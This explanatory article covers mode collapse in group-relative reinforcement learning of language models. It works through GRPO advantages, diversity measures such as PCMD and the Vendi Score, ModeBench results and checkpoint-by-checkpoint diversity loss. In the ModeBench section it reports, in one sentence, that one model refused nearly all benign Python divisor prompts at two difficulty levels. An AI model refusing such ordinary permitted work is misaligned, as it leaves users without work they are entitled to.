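# Mode collapse in group-relative reinforcement learning of language models, and how to counter it

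## How group-relative training works and what collapse means

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of response, even though others would be as good. If a collapsed model is asked for ten stories, most of them may share a plot, and if it is asked for ten solutions to an algebra problem, it may use the same method every time. Mode collapse appears mainly after pretraining, when a model learns to continue text from a large corpus. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the better-rated ones more likely. This usually raises accuracy on a single attempt, but the responses often become less varied.

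A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model the *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training.

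Each rollout needs a score. A *verifiable reward* comes from a checker, which compares the final answer with the known one or runs unit tests on code. A *preference reward* comes from a model trained on, or standing in for, people's judgements of which response is better. Preference rewards came first, as Robert and Qader (2026) recount in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators ranked responses, developers trained a reward model on the rankings, and the policy learned from that model's scores. This was slow and expensive, and verifiable rewards removed the need for annotators by restricting training to problems with a checkable answer. But a checker that checks only the final answer gives the same score to two quite different methods that reach the same answer.

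### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt.

The update begins with sampling. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that builds on GRPO. The reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into *advantages*:

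$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a maths problem and two reach the right answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Each correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the variance is $(2 \times 0.5625 + 6 \times 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and a wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54. *DAPO* uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling.

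The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are correct, but the advantage does not depend on how unusual the rollout's method is. If one of the two correct rollouts in the worked example uses a standard substitution and the other uses a geometric trick that the policy almost never tries, both get +1.73.

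Every token in a rollout then takes on that rollout's advantage, and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, within a limit. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

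where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. With the common default $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has grown by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage none once its probability has fallen by 20%. For a token at 0.01, the incentive to grow ends at 0.012. Clipping has work to do only when developers take several gradient steps before sampling afresh. *DAPO* takes 16. The original *DeepSeekMath* run took one, so $\rho$ was exactly 1 when the gradient was computed and the limit never came into play.

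Many recipes add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy usually taken at the start of the run. For each token, GRPO estimates the distance as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the estimate by a weight of 0.04. *DAPO* omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

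### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does, and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. A KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the policy, but it carries no information about the task. Eight correct rollouts that use eight different methods therefore give GRPO no more information than eight copies of one solution.

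Such groups are common. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, counted 3,282 of them among 20,832 groups (15.75%) over three passes through the data. In maths training, the share of prompts with only correct rollouts grows as the policy improves. *DAPO* responds by discarding uniform groups and sampling until the batch is full. In *MR-IQA-2*, this removed all the uniform groups but took 1.87 times as many samples.

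*LEEPS* (2026) calls this a "zero-variance group". *EP-GRPO* (2026) calls it "zero-variance collapse", which is less clear because the word "collapse" refers to the learning signal, not the policy. A policy that has narrowed to a single correct solution will produce zero-variance groups, but so will a policy that fails a hard problem in eight different ways.

### Three meanings of collapse

Even when researchers use "collapse" to mean a loss of variety, they may be referring to falling token entropy, a shrinking range of correct solutions, or responses that sound alike.

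*Token entropy* is the policy's average uncertainty about the next token. At a given position it is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, summed over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69; if one of them rises to 0.99, the entropy drops to 0.06. *DAPO* reports that token entropy fell quickly in plain PPO and GRPO runs, until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical, and calls this entropy collapse. Tracking entropy takes little extra compute, since the training code already has the probabilities.

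*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) defines the range of correct solutions over whole responses, excluding the wrong ones. If $Z(x)$ is the total probability that the policy gives to correct responses to prompt $x$, then $q(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)/Z(x)$ describes how it spreads that probability among them. Training on a verifiable reward pushes $Z$ up and leaves $q$ unconstrained. Collapse in this sense means that $q$ concentrates on a few *modes*, which are groups of responses that count as the same answer, method or manner of writing. Lochab and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which solutions that are already likely appear in more rollouts and so receive more of the reinforcement.

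Token entropy can rise while a model's final answers become more concentrated. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per question from several models before and after reinforcement learning. In ProRL, a small reasoning model whose developers used an extended form of GRPO, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of that fall reflects higher accuracy, because answer entropy includes wrong answers and the share of correct responses rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Answer entropy also doesn't measure variety of method, since two different derivations of the same number count as one answer.

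*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), in contrast, found that variety of wording closely followed token entropy. It trained one 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO under four settings that raised or lowered token entropy, and measured how many distinct five-word sequences the responses contained. The average rank correlation between this measure and entropy was 0.88. The two findings are compatible, because token entropy seems to be a good guide to variety of wording within one training setup but a poor guide to variety of answers across different models.

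Most users will recognise mode collapse as sameness in a model's writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on stories that open with "Once upon a time". The tuned versions' stories vary much less in meaning with every prompting method tested. The comparison covers all of post-training, so the loss of variety can't be attributed to reinforcement learning specifically.

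Different models may also give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts and found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how much this proves. They point out that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and almost any set of on-topic answers would be more similar than those. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Some remains after a fairer comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to settle whether the larger thesis holds.

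"Model collapse" is a different problem, in which models trained on the output of earlier models degrade, losing rare material over successive generations. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single training run on human-written prompts. Specialists also mix up the names. EleutherAI, a research group, lists a paper about mode collapse as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while the ICLR conference site lists it as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

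### Early reports

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators that sometimes end up producing only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to a language model, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, with many tokens above 99% probability. When asked for a random integer up to 100, it favoured 97, while the untuned model spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not help. Little changed at 1.4, and the text became incoherent at 1.9.

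The post blamed RLHF, but its author later added a correction, citing several sources who said OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A reply from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not show the preference for 97. It also found no consistent difference in entropy between the base model and the tuned ones. A commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure, giving the example of a model over-optimised for cheerful text whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model can have many ways to word each sentence even though it always tells the same story.

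In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example responses) and after RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF, as measured by distinct word sequences and by distance in meaning between sentences. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. The gap was small between summaries of different posts, and there was no gap in the first tests on instruction following, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

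This result comes from a small, old model trained using PPO with a learned preference reward, so we can infer little about a current GRPO run from the size of the effect. *DeepSeekMath* gave a first hint about GRPO itself by reporting that training improved the majority vote over several samples but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

### Who is affected

Losing diversity first hurts people who sample many attempts and keep the best or take a vote. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) says this loss limits voting among sampled answers, pass@k sampling and, more broadly, the use of more computation per question. Wu and colleagues report that on a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and its starting model 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

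Mode collapse hurts writers differently, because a draft that is good on its own may be the same draft everyone else gets. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning might be the better choice for uses such as story generation and red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. There is less evidence of harm to users who want more than one viewpoint. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on gwern.net, argues that collapsed models can no longer stand in for varied populations in psychology or economics, but it offers no measurements.

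Mode collapse may not harm someone who asks a factual question once. If a problem has a single right answer, training should concentrate probability on it. Collapse does harm when several answers, or several ways of reaching one answer, would be useful.

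## Measuring whether a model's outputs have narrowed

To measure whether a model's outputs have narrowed, an evaluator needs many responses to the same prompt, and the prompt must have several good answers. Requests for stories or meal plans work well, as do puzzles with many solutions. A maths problem works only if the evaluator can tell one solution method from another.

Temperature and top-p (a cutoff that discards the least likely tokens) affect how much samples vary, so they have to be the same for every model compared, as do the prompt wording and the number of samples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* drew 16 responses per prompt from every checkpoint of the Olmo 3 model at temperature 0.6, although 1.0 is the recommended setting for the base model. It removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so its results describe only the final answers, which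 might be the same even when the reasoning varies.

The evaluator then decides which responses count as the same mode, preferably before seeing any results, since the choice can change them.

Quality and diversity need separate scores, because a base model that gives many different wrong answers will look more diverse than a trained model that gives a few different correct ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* therefore computed diversity twice, over all responses and over only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the diversity loss remained when only correct responses were counted. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, under 10% remained, so most of the apparent collapse there came from the loss of incorrect programs.

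Finally, the evaluator runs the same test on the checkpoint where training started. A diversity score of 0.3 suggests narrowing only if that checkpoint scored higher, such as 0.8.

### Counting correct answers and correct modes

If one response is correct with probability $P$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct is $\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $P$, and plugging in the observed share of correct responses gives an estimate that is too low on average. The unbiased method is to draw $N \ge k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible subsets of size $k$ contain at least one of them:

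$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 16, this puts pass@8 at 0.77, while the plug-in formula gives 0.66.

A policy that solves every problem by the same method gets a perfect pass@k. To see variety, the evaluator has to count modes. Let $q_c$ be the share of the correct probability that falls on mode $c$. The expected number of different correct modes among $K$ responses is

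$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \big[1-(1-Pq_c)^K\big]$$

Replacing $c$, the number of correct responses, in the pass@k estimator with the number of responses in each mode, then summing the results over modes, gives an unbiased estimate of the expected number of distinct modes among $k$ responses.

But distinct@K also rises with accuracy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose a measure that does not. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the chance that two correct responses belong to different modes:

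$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Ecologists use the same formula, the Gini–Simpson index, to measure species diversity. Its value is 0 if every correct response uses the same mode and $1-1/m$ if the policy spreads correct responses evenly over $m$ modes. The quantity $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$ is an effective number of modes.

Suppose a problem has three correct modes. An early checkpoint is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly among them. A later checkpoint is always right but gives one mode 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

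| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 100% |
| Split among correct modes | 33/33/33 | 90/5/5 |
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| PCMD | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Effective number of modes | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The number of distinct modes more than doubles, while diversity among correct answers collapses. Someone who tracked only distinct@8 would report that training had made the model more varied.

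To estimate PCMD from $n_+$ correct responses, of which $n_m$ fall in mode $m$, compute

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1-\frac{\sum_m n_m(n_m-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

for each prompt and average over prompts. This requires at least two correct responses. The early checkpoint in the example would manage that in only 19% of groups of eight, so a weak model needs many more samples, or most prompts will drop out of the average. d'Aliberti and colleagues regard an estimate as well supported when at least 30 prompts qualify.

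PCMD also barely changes with the number of rare modes. A policy that splits its correct answers 90/10 between two modes has a PCMD of 0.18. If it spread that last 10% evenly over ten modes, its PCMD would be 0.19. Anyone who cares about unusual solutions should also report distinct@K at a large $K$.

### What pass@k showed in 2025

The early argument over whether reinforcement learning narrows a model relied on pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, in maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained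 version at $k=128$. In a separate run, measured at several points during training, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Over hundreds of attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 GSM8K maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound derivation. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so low token entropy explains only part of the loss.

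Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing reasoning easier to sample but adds no new reasoning. One objection is that the runs were too short for a policy to discover anything, and they left open whether scaling up training would let it overtake the base model. The evidence on longer training is thin. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the obvious test case. It did worse than its starting model in Wu and colleagues' leg-counting test, but a single puzzle can't settle the question. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B kept a wide lead over their starting models, but it stopped at 16 attempts, before many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. Their 2025 result is solid for the models and recipes they tested, but it doesn't establish a general limit on what reinforcement learning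 can do.

### ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench so that the checker returns the mode together with the verdict. This avoids relying on a second model to judge whether two answers really differ. The benchmark has five kinds of problem, each at five levels of difficulty, with 384 training and 128 test problems per level.

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers differ if they have | Known modes per problem (level 1 average) |
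|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Finish a colouring in which no edge joins two vertices of one colour | Different colourings | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target with given numbers | Different calculations | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Different lists of divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | Different intermediate equations | 5 |
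| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that satisfy dietary limits | Different sets of ingredients | 18 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The solutions $3+6+9$ and $6\times9\div3$ count as two modes, while $6+3+9$ is the same mode as $3+6+9$.

Other definitions would also be reasonable. For Python, d'Aliberti and colleagues tried treating a divisor and its partner (3 and 6 for the number 18) as the same choice. At level 2, this shrank the gap between two trained models from 0.43 modes to 0.08. The other domains were less sensitive to the choice of definition.

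The benchmark is mainly used in training experiments, covered in a later section, but the group also tested seven frontier models on levels 1 to 3: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every problem eight times. After correction for formatting slips, the models got 99.1% of the questions right. Their mean PCMD was 0.232, so two correct answers to the same problem matched more than three-quarters of the time. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570, though it could answer only 27% of its prompts.

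The concentration is easiest to see in graph colouring at level 3. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 128 problems eight times, and all 1,024 responses were correct. The eight attempts at a problem produced 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the answers had been spread evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have been identical.

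Some of this comes from the prompts, which ask for a bare final answer and sometimes include guidance on how to find it. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the guidance from MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost 0.9 more modes per eight correct answers at levels 2 and 3. GPT-5.4 gained 0.8 at level 2 but only 0.2 at level 3, and the results for Grok 4.3 were inconclusive. The Python scores are also incomplete because Claude Opus 5 refused nearly all of those prompts at levels 2 and 3. A different prompt format removed almost all the refusals.

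### Sampling more, hotter or from two models

Even if a model knows other solutions, sampling it many times may not produce them. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. In graph colouring, the model produced between 1.7 and 2.6 colourings per problem, depending on the level. In MathIR at levels 2 and 3, it produced about one of at least five known routes. The Python problems at those levels have more than 300 solutions on average, but the model produced fewer than two.

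Except in PantryPlan, the curves are almost flat well before the end. Going from 256 to 512 attempts added nothing measurable in MathIR at levels 2 and 3, and at most 0.27 of a colouring. In PantryPlan, the same doubling added 0.6 to 0.7 of a mode, and the model reached between five and seven of the 16 or 17 known ingredient sets. More sampling would probably find more of them, but each new set would take more attempts than the last.

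Raising the temperature made GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs more varied, at least with its reasoning turned off. Between temperature 0 and 2, distinct@8 rose from 0.67 to 1.15 and pass@8 from 65.6% to 79.4%, while the accuracy of a single response fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. Since distinct@8 also rises when the model solves more problems, a better measure of variety is distinct@8 minus pass@8, the average number of modes beyond the first. This rose from 0.02 to 0.35, a small gain in variety.

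Results differed for other models. Raising Grok 4.3's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered its accuracy by two points and did not clearly increase the number of modes. With the same change, Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, and most of its responses reached the length limit. An evaluator who wants to try higher temperatures has to test each model separately and monitor its accuracy.

Turning off reasoning lowered pass@8 and the number of modes in all five models tested with and without reasoning. PCMD rose from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 but fell from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

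Different models settle on different answers, so mixing them is another easy option. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared four responses from each of two models with eight from either model alone. All 21 possible pairs produced more modes than the average of their two members, by 0.12 to 0.27, but only 10 produced more than both members. For the other 11, a user who already knew which model was more varied could have taken all eight responses from it and done as well or better.

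### Measures for open-ended text

Stories and essays have no checker to sort responses into modes, so researchers use measures of how much the texts differ. Each measure is a proxy for a reader's judgement.

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The model's average uncertainty about the next token | Whether different wording leads to a different answer or plot |
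| Lexical diversity | The number of distinct word sequences, often adjusted for length | Paraphrase, which it counts as variety |
| Embedding distance | The average distance between vectors that represent each response's meaning | Layout and structure, and differences of detail within one topic |
| Inference-based diversity | How often a classifier finds that one response contradicts another instead of implying it | Whether a contradiction reflects a second viewpoint or just incoherence |
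| Vendi Score | An effective number of different responses | Whatever the underlying similarity measure misses |

Lexical and embedding-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the lexical measure for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used a wider range of phrases to write more similar stories, so a team that tracked only distinct word sequences would have missed the collapse.

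The Vendi Score starts from a table of similarities between every two responses, usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings. As *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) sets out, the evaluator takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of this matrix, scales them to sum to one, and computes

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_r \lambda_r\log\lambda_r\Big)$$

Identical responses score 1, and $m$ completely unrelated responses score $m$.

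The Vendi Score can distinguish between sets of outputs that have the same average distance. Suppose four stories form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common. The average distance between stories is 0.67 and the Vendi Score is 2. If all four stories are instead different, and every two have a similarity of one third, the average distance is still 0.67 but the Vendi Score is 3.5. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi Score for this reason, since the aim in creative work is to know how many different ideas there are.

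The score depends on the embedding model. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* recomputed its results with five embedding models and found that the rankings mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 with its main embedding model. The absolute values differ, however, so scores from papers that use different embedding models aren't comparable. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* uses one embedding model throughout and scores each prompt separately before averaging, which keeps differences between prompts from being counted as diversity in the model's outputs.

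*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well embeddings match what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. For form, the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. The ratings for form followed features such as bullet lists, headings and length, which embeddings barely register.

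That is a reason to use several measures, though broad findings of similar outputs hold up across them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models repeat themselves under each of three embedding models and under a purely lexical measure.

### Stories

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) used comparisons instead of absolute scores. Judges read a reference story and two candidates for the same prompt, then picked the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where people write to prompts. To limit copying, they used only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models wrote stories for the same 44 prompts.

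Two groups of human annotators agreed on 86% of 100 such comparisons. When the reference was by one model and the candidates were by a human and a different model, the annotators picked the model's story 91% of the time. An automatic method that matched the annotators' choices in 82% of cases then made tens of thousands of comparisons. For most of the larger models, a candidate from the same model as the reference won 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by humans, the human candidate won 31% of the time.

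So a story by one person tends to be closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that large models write a kind of average narrative, which is close to many human stories but lacks their variety. The percentages depend on which models are in the pool. Human stories won 7% of the time against four leading models and 50% against checkpoints of a small Olmo model, whose stories were unlike human ones. The method can rank sources within a pool, but its scores can't be carried over to another study.

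They also tried two common remedies. One was negative prompting, where each model's prompt contained all the earlier stories in its pool, including those by other models, and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

The temperature test covered only three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, at temperatures up to 1.0. For the checkpoint trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the rate of self-resemblance fell from 99% at temperature 0.2 to 77% at 1.0. The rate hardly changed for the two later checkpoints, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that preference tuning weakened the effect of temperature in this model, but it doesn't show how the leading models would behave.

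Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about shared prompts also applies to stories, and D K and Hatzel addressed it by using human stories written to the same prompts. For cases where no human stories exist, *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) compares stories by different models on one prompt with stories by different models on separate prompts with similar meanings.

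### Poems

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) covers 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models, in 15 poetic forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits varied by model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

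The models still produce many rarer rhymes. Even Qwen3 4B, the weakest at rhyming, produced nearly 10,000 different rhyming pairs within two lines of each other, but it used most of them very rarely. In every model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes. The figure was 12% for a collection of published human poems, although that collection holds only 1,442 poems and has a different mix of forms and subjects.

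Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are lazy, not incapable. This seems to conflict with ModeBench, where 512 attempts did not produce known solutions. Much of the difference comes from how the studies sampled. Matthews and Hamilton used about 70,000 different prompts and took roughly one poem per model for each, so much of the long tail may come from the variety of the prompts. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated the same prompt. A model can use a wide vocabulary across all its work and still give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so repeated samples from one prompt are the better test for mode collapse.

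### Same meaning, different form

Qiu and colleagues also used their 25 measures to compare 18 models, with at least 30 responses per model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. They wanted to know whether two models differ more than two responses from the same model do. For each measure they computed

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

where $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between responses by one model to a prompt, $D_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between responses by different models to that prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ comes from random pairs across all models and prompts. A value of 1 means that switching models adds no variety, and a value of 0 means that two models are as far apart as random pairs.

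$N$ was 0.91 when measured by embedding similarity, the highest value among all 25 measures. It was 0.34 when measured by overlap of exact wording, and about 0.1 when measured by how responses open and close. The models say much the same things but differ in wording and presentation, so someone who relied on embeddings alone would conclude that they are nearly interchangeable.

The choice of measure also affects whether models appear to be converging over time. Qiu and colleagues followed five open-weight model families from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by almost 10% when measured by sentence-level matching. The distance changed significantly on 21 measures, and increased on 14 of them.

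The trend was more consistent within a single model, whose responses to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models differ in size and architecture from year to year, so the trend can't be attributed to any one part of their training.

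## Finding which stage of training narrowed the outputs

A developer can find which stage narrowed a model's outputs by running the same diversity test, with the same prompts and settings, on every checkpoint. A typical training run has four checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after preference tuning, and the final model after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

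If the base model has diversity $D_0$ and a stage takes diversity from $D_{\text{before}}$ to $D_{\text{after}}$, the effect of that stage is

$$\frac{D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}}{D_0}$$

If a model's diversity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in fine-tuning, then to 0.18 and 0.16 in the next two stages, it lost 50% of its base diversity in fine-tuning and 5% in each later stage.

The base model is hard to compare with later checkpoints because it continues text, while they expect a request in a chat format. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tests a diversity measure on four Olmo 2 checkpoints, giving the base model raw text and the others their chat template. Part of the drop in diversity between the base model and the next checkpoint may therefore come from the change of prompt. To measure the prompt's effect, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had an Olmo base model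 continue *New Yorker* stories, first from the raw text and then with the written instruction that the tuned models received. The instruction alone cut the variance in style across its continuations from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. On two other story collections it made almost no difference, so it is worth running the base model both ways to check.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this, since most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives Llama 3 as an example. Most public evidence therefore comes from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, and its Olmo and Tülu models.

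### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model along three routes. It tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks.

The Think models were first fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained with DPO, followed by a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct models went through the same kinds of stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from more sources and did not include the reasoning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO, each with a different reward or length of training.

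The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance.

| Task | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL | Kept by RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95% |
| MATH-Algebra | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 | 95% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 105% |
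| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 103% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |

The Think models lost diversity almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning restored a little of it. The Instruct models lost diversity more gradually. The Think models ended with 38% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct models with 34%.

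The averages hide large differences between tasks. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the Instruct models' loss of diversity on HumanEval, but DPO caused the loss on CRUXEval, which also involves code. Developers should therefore test the kind of task they care about, such as writing stories.

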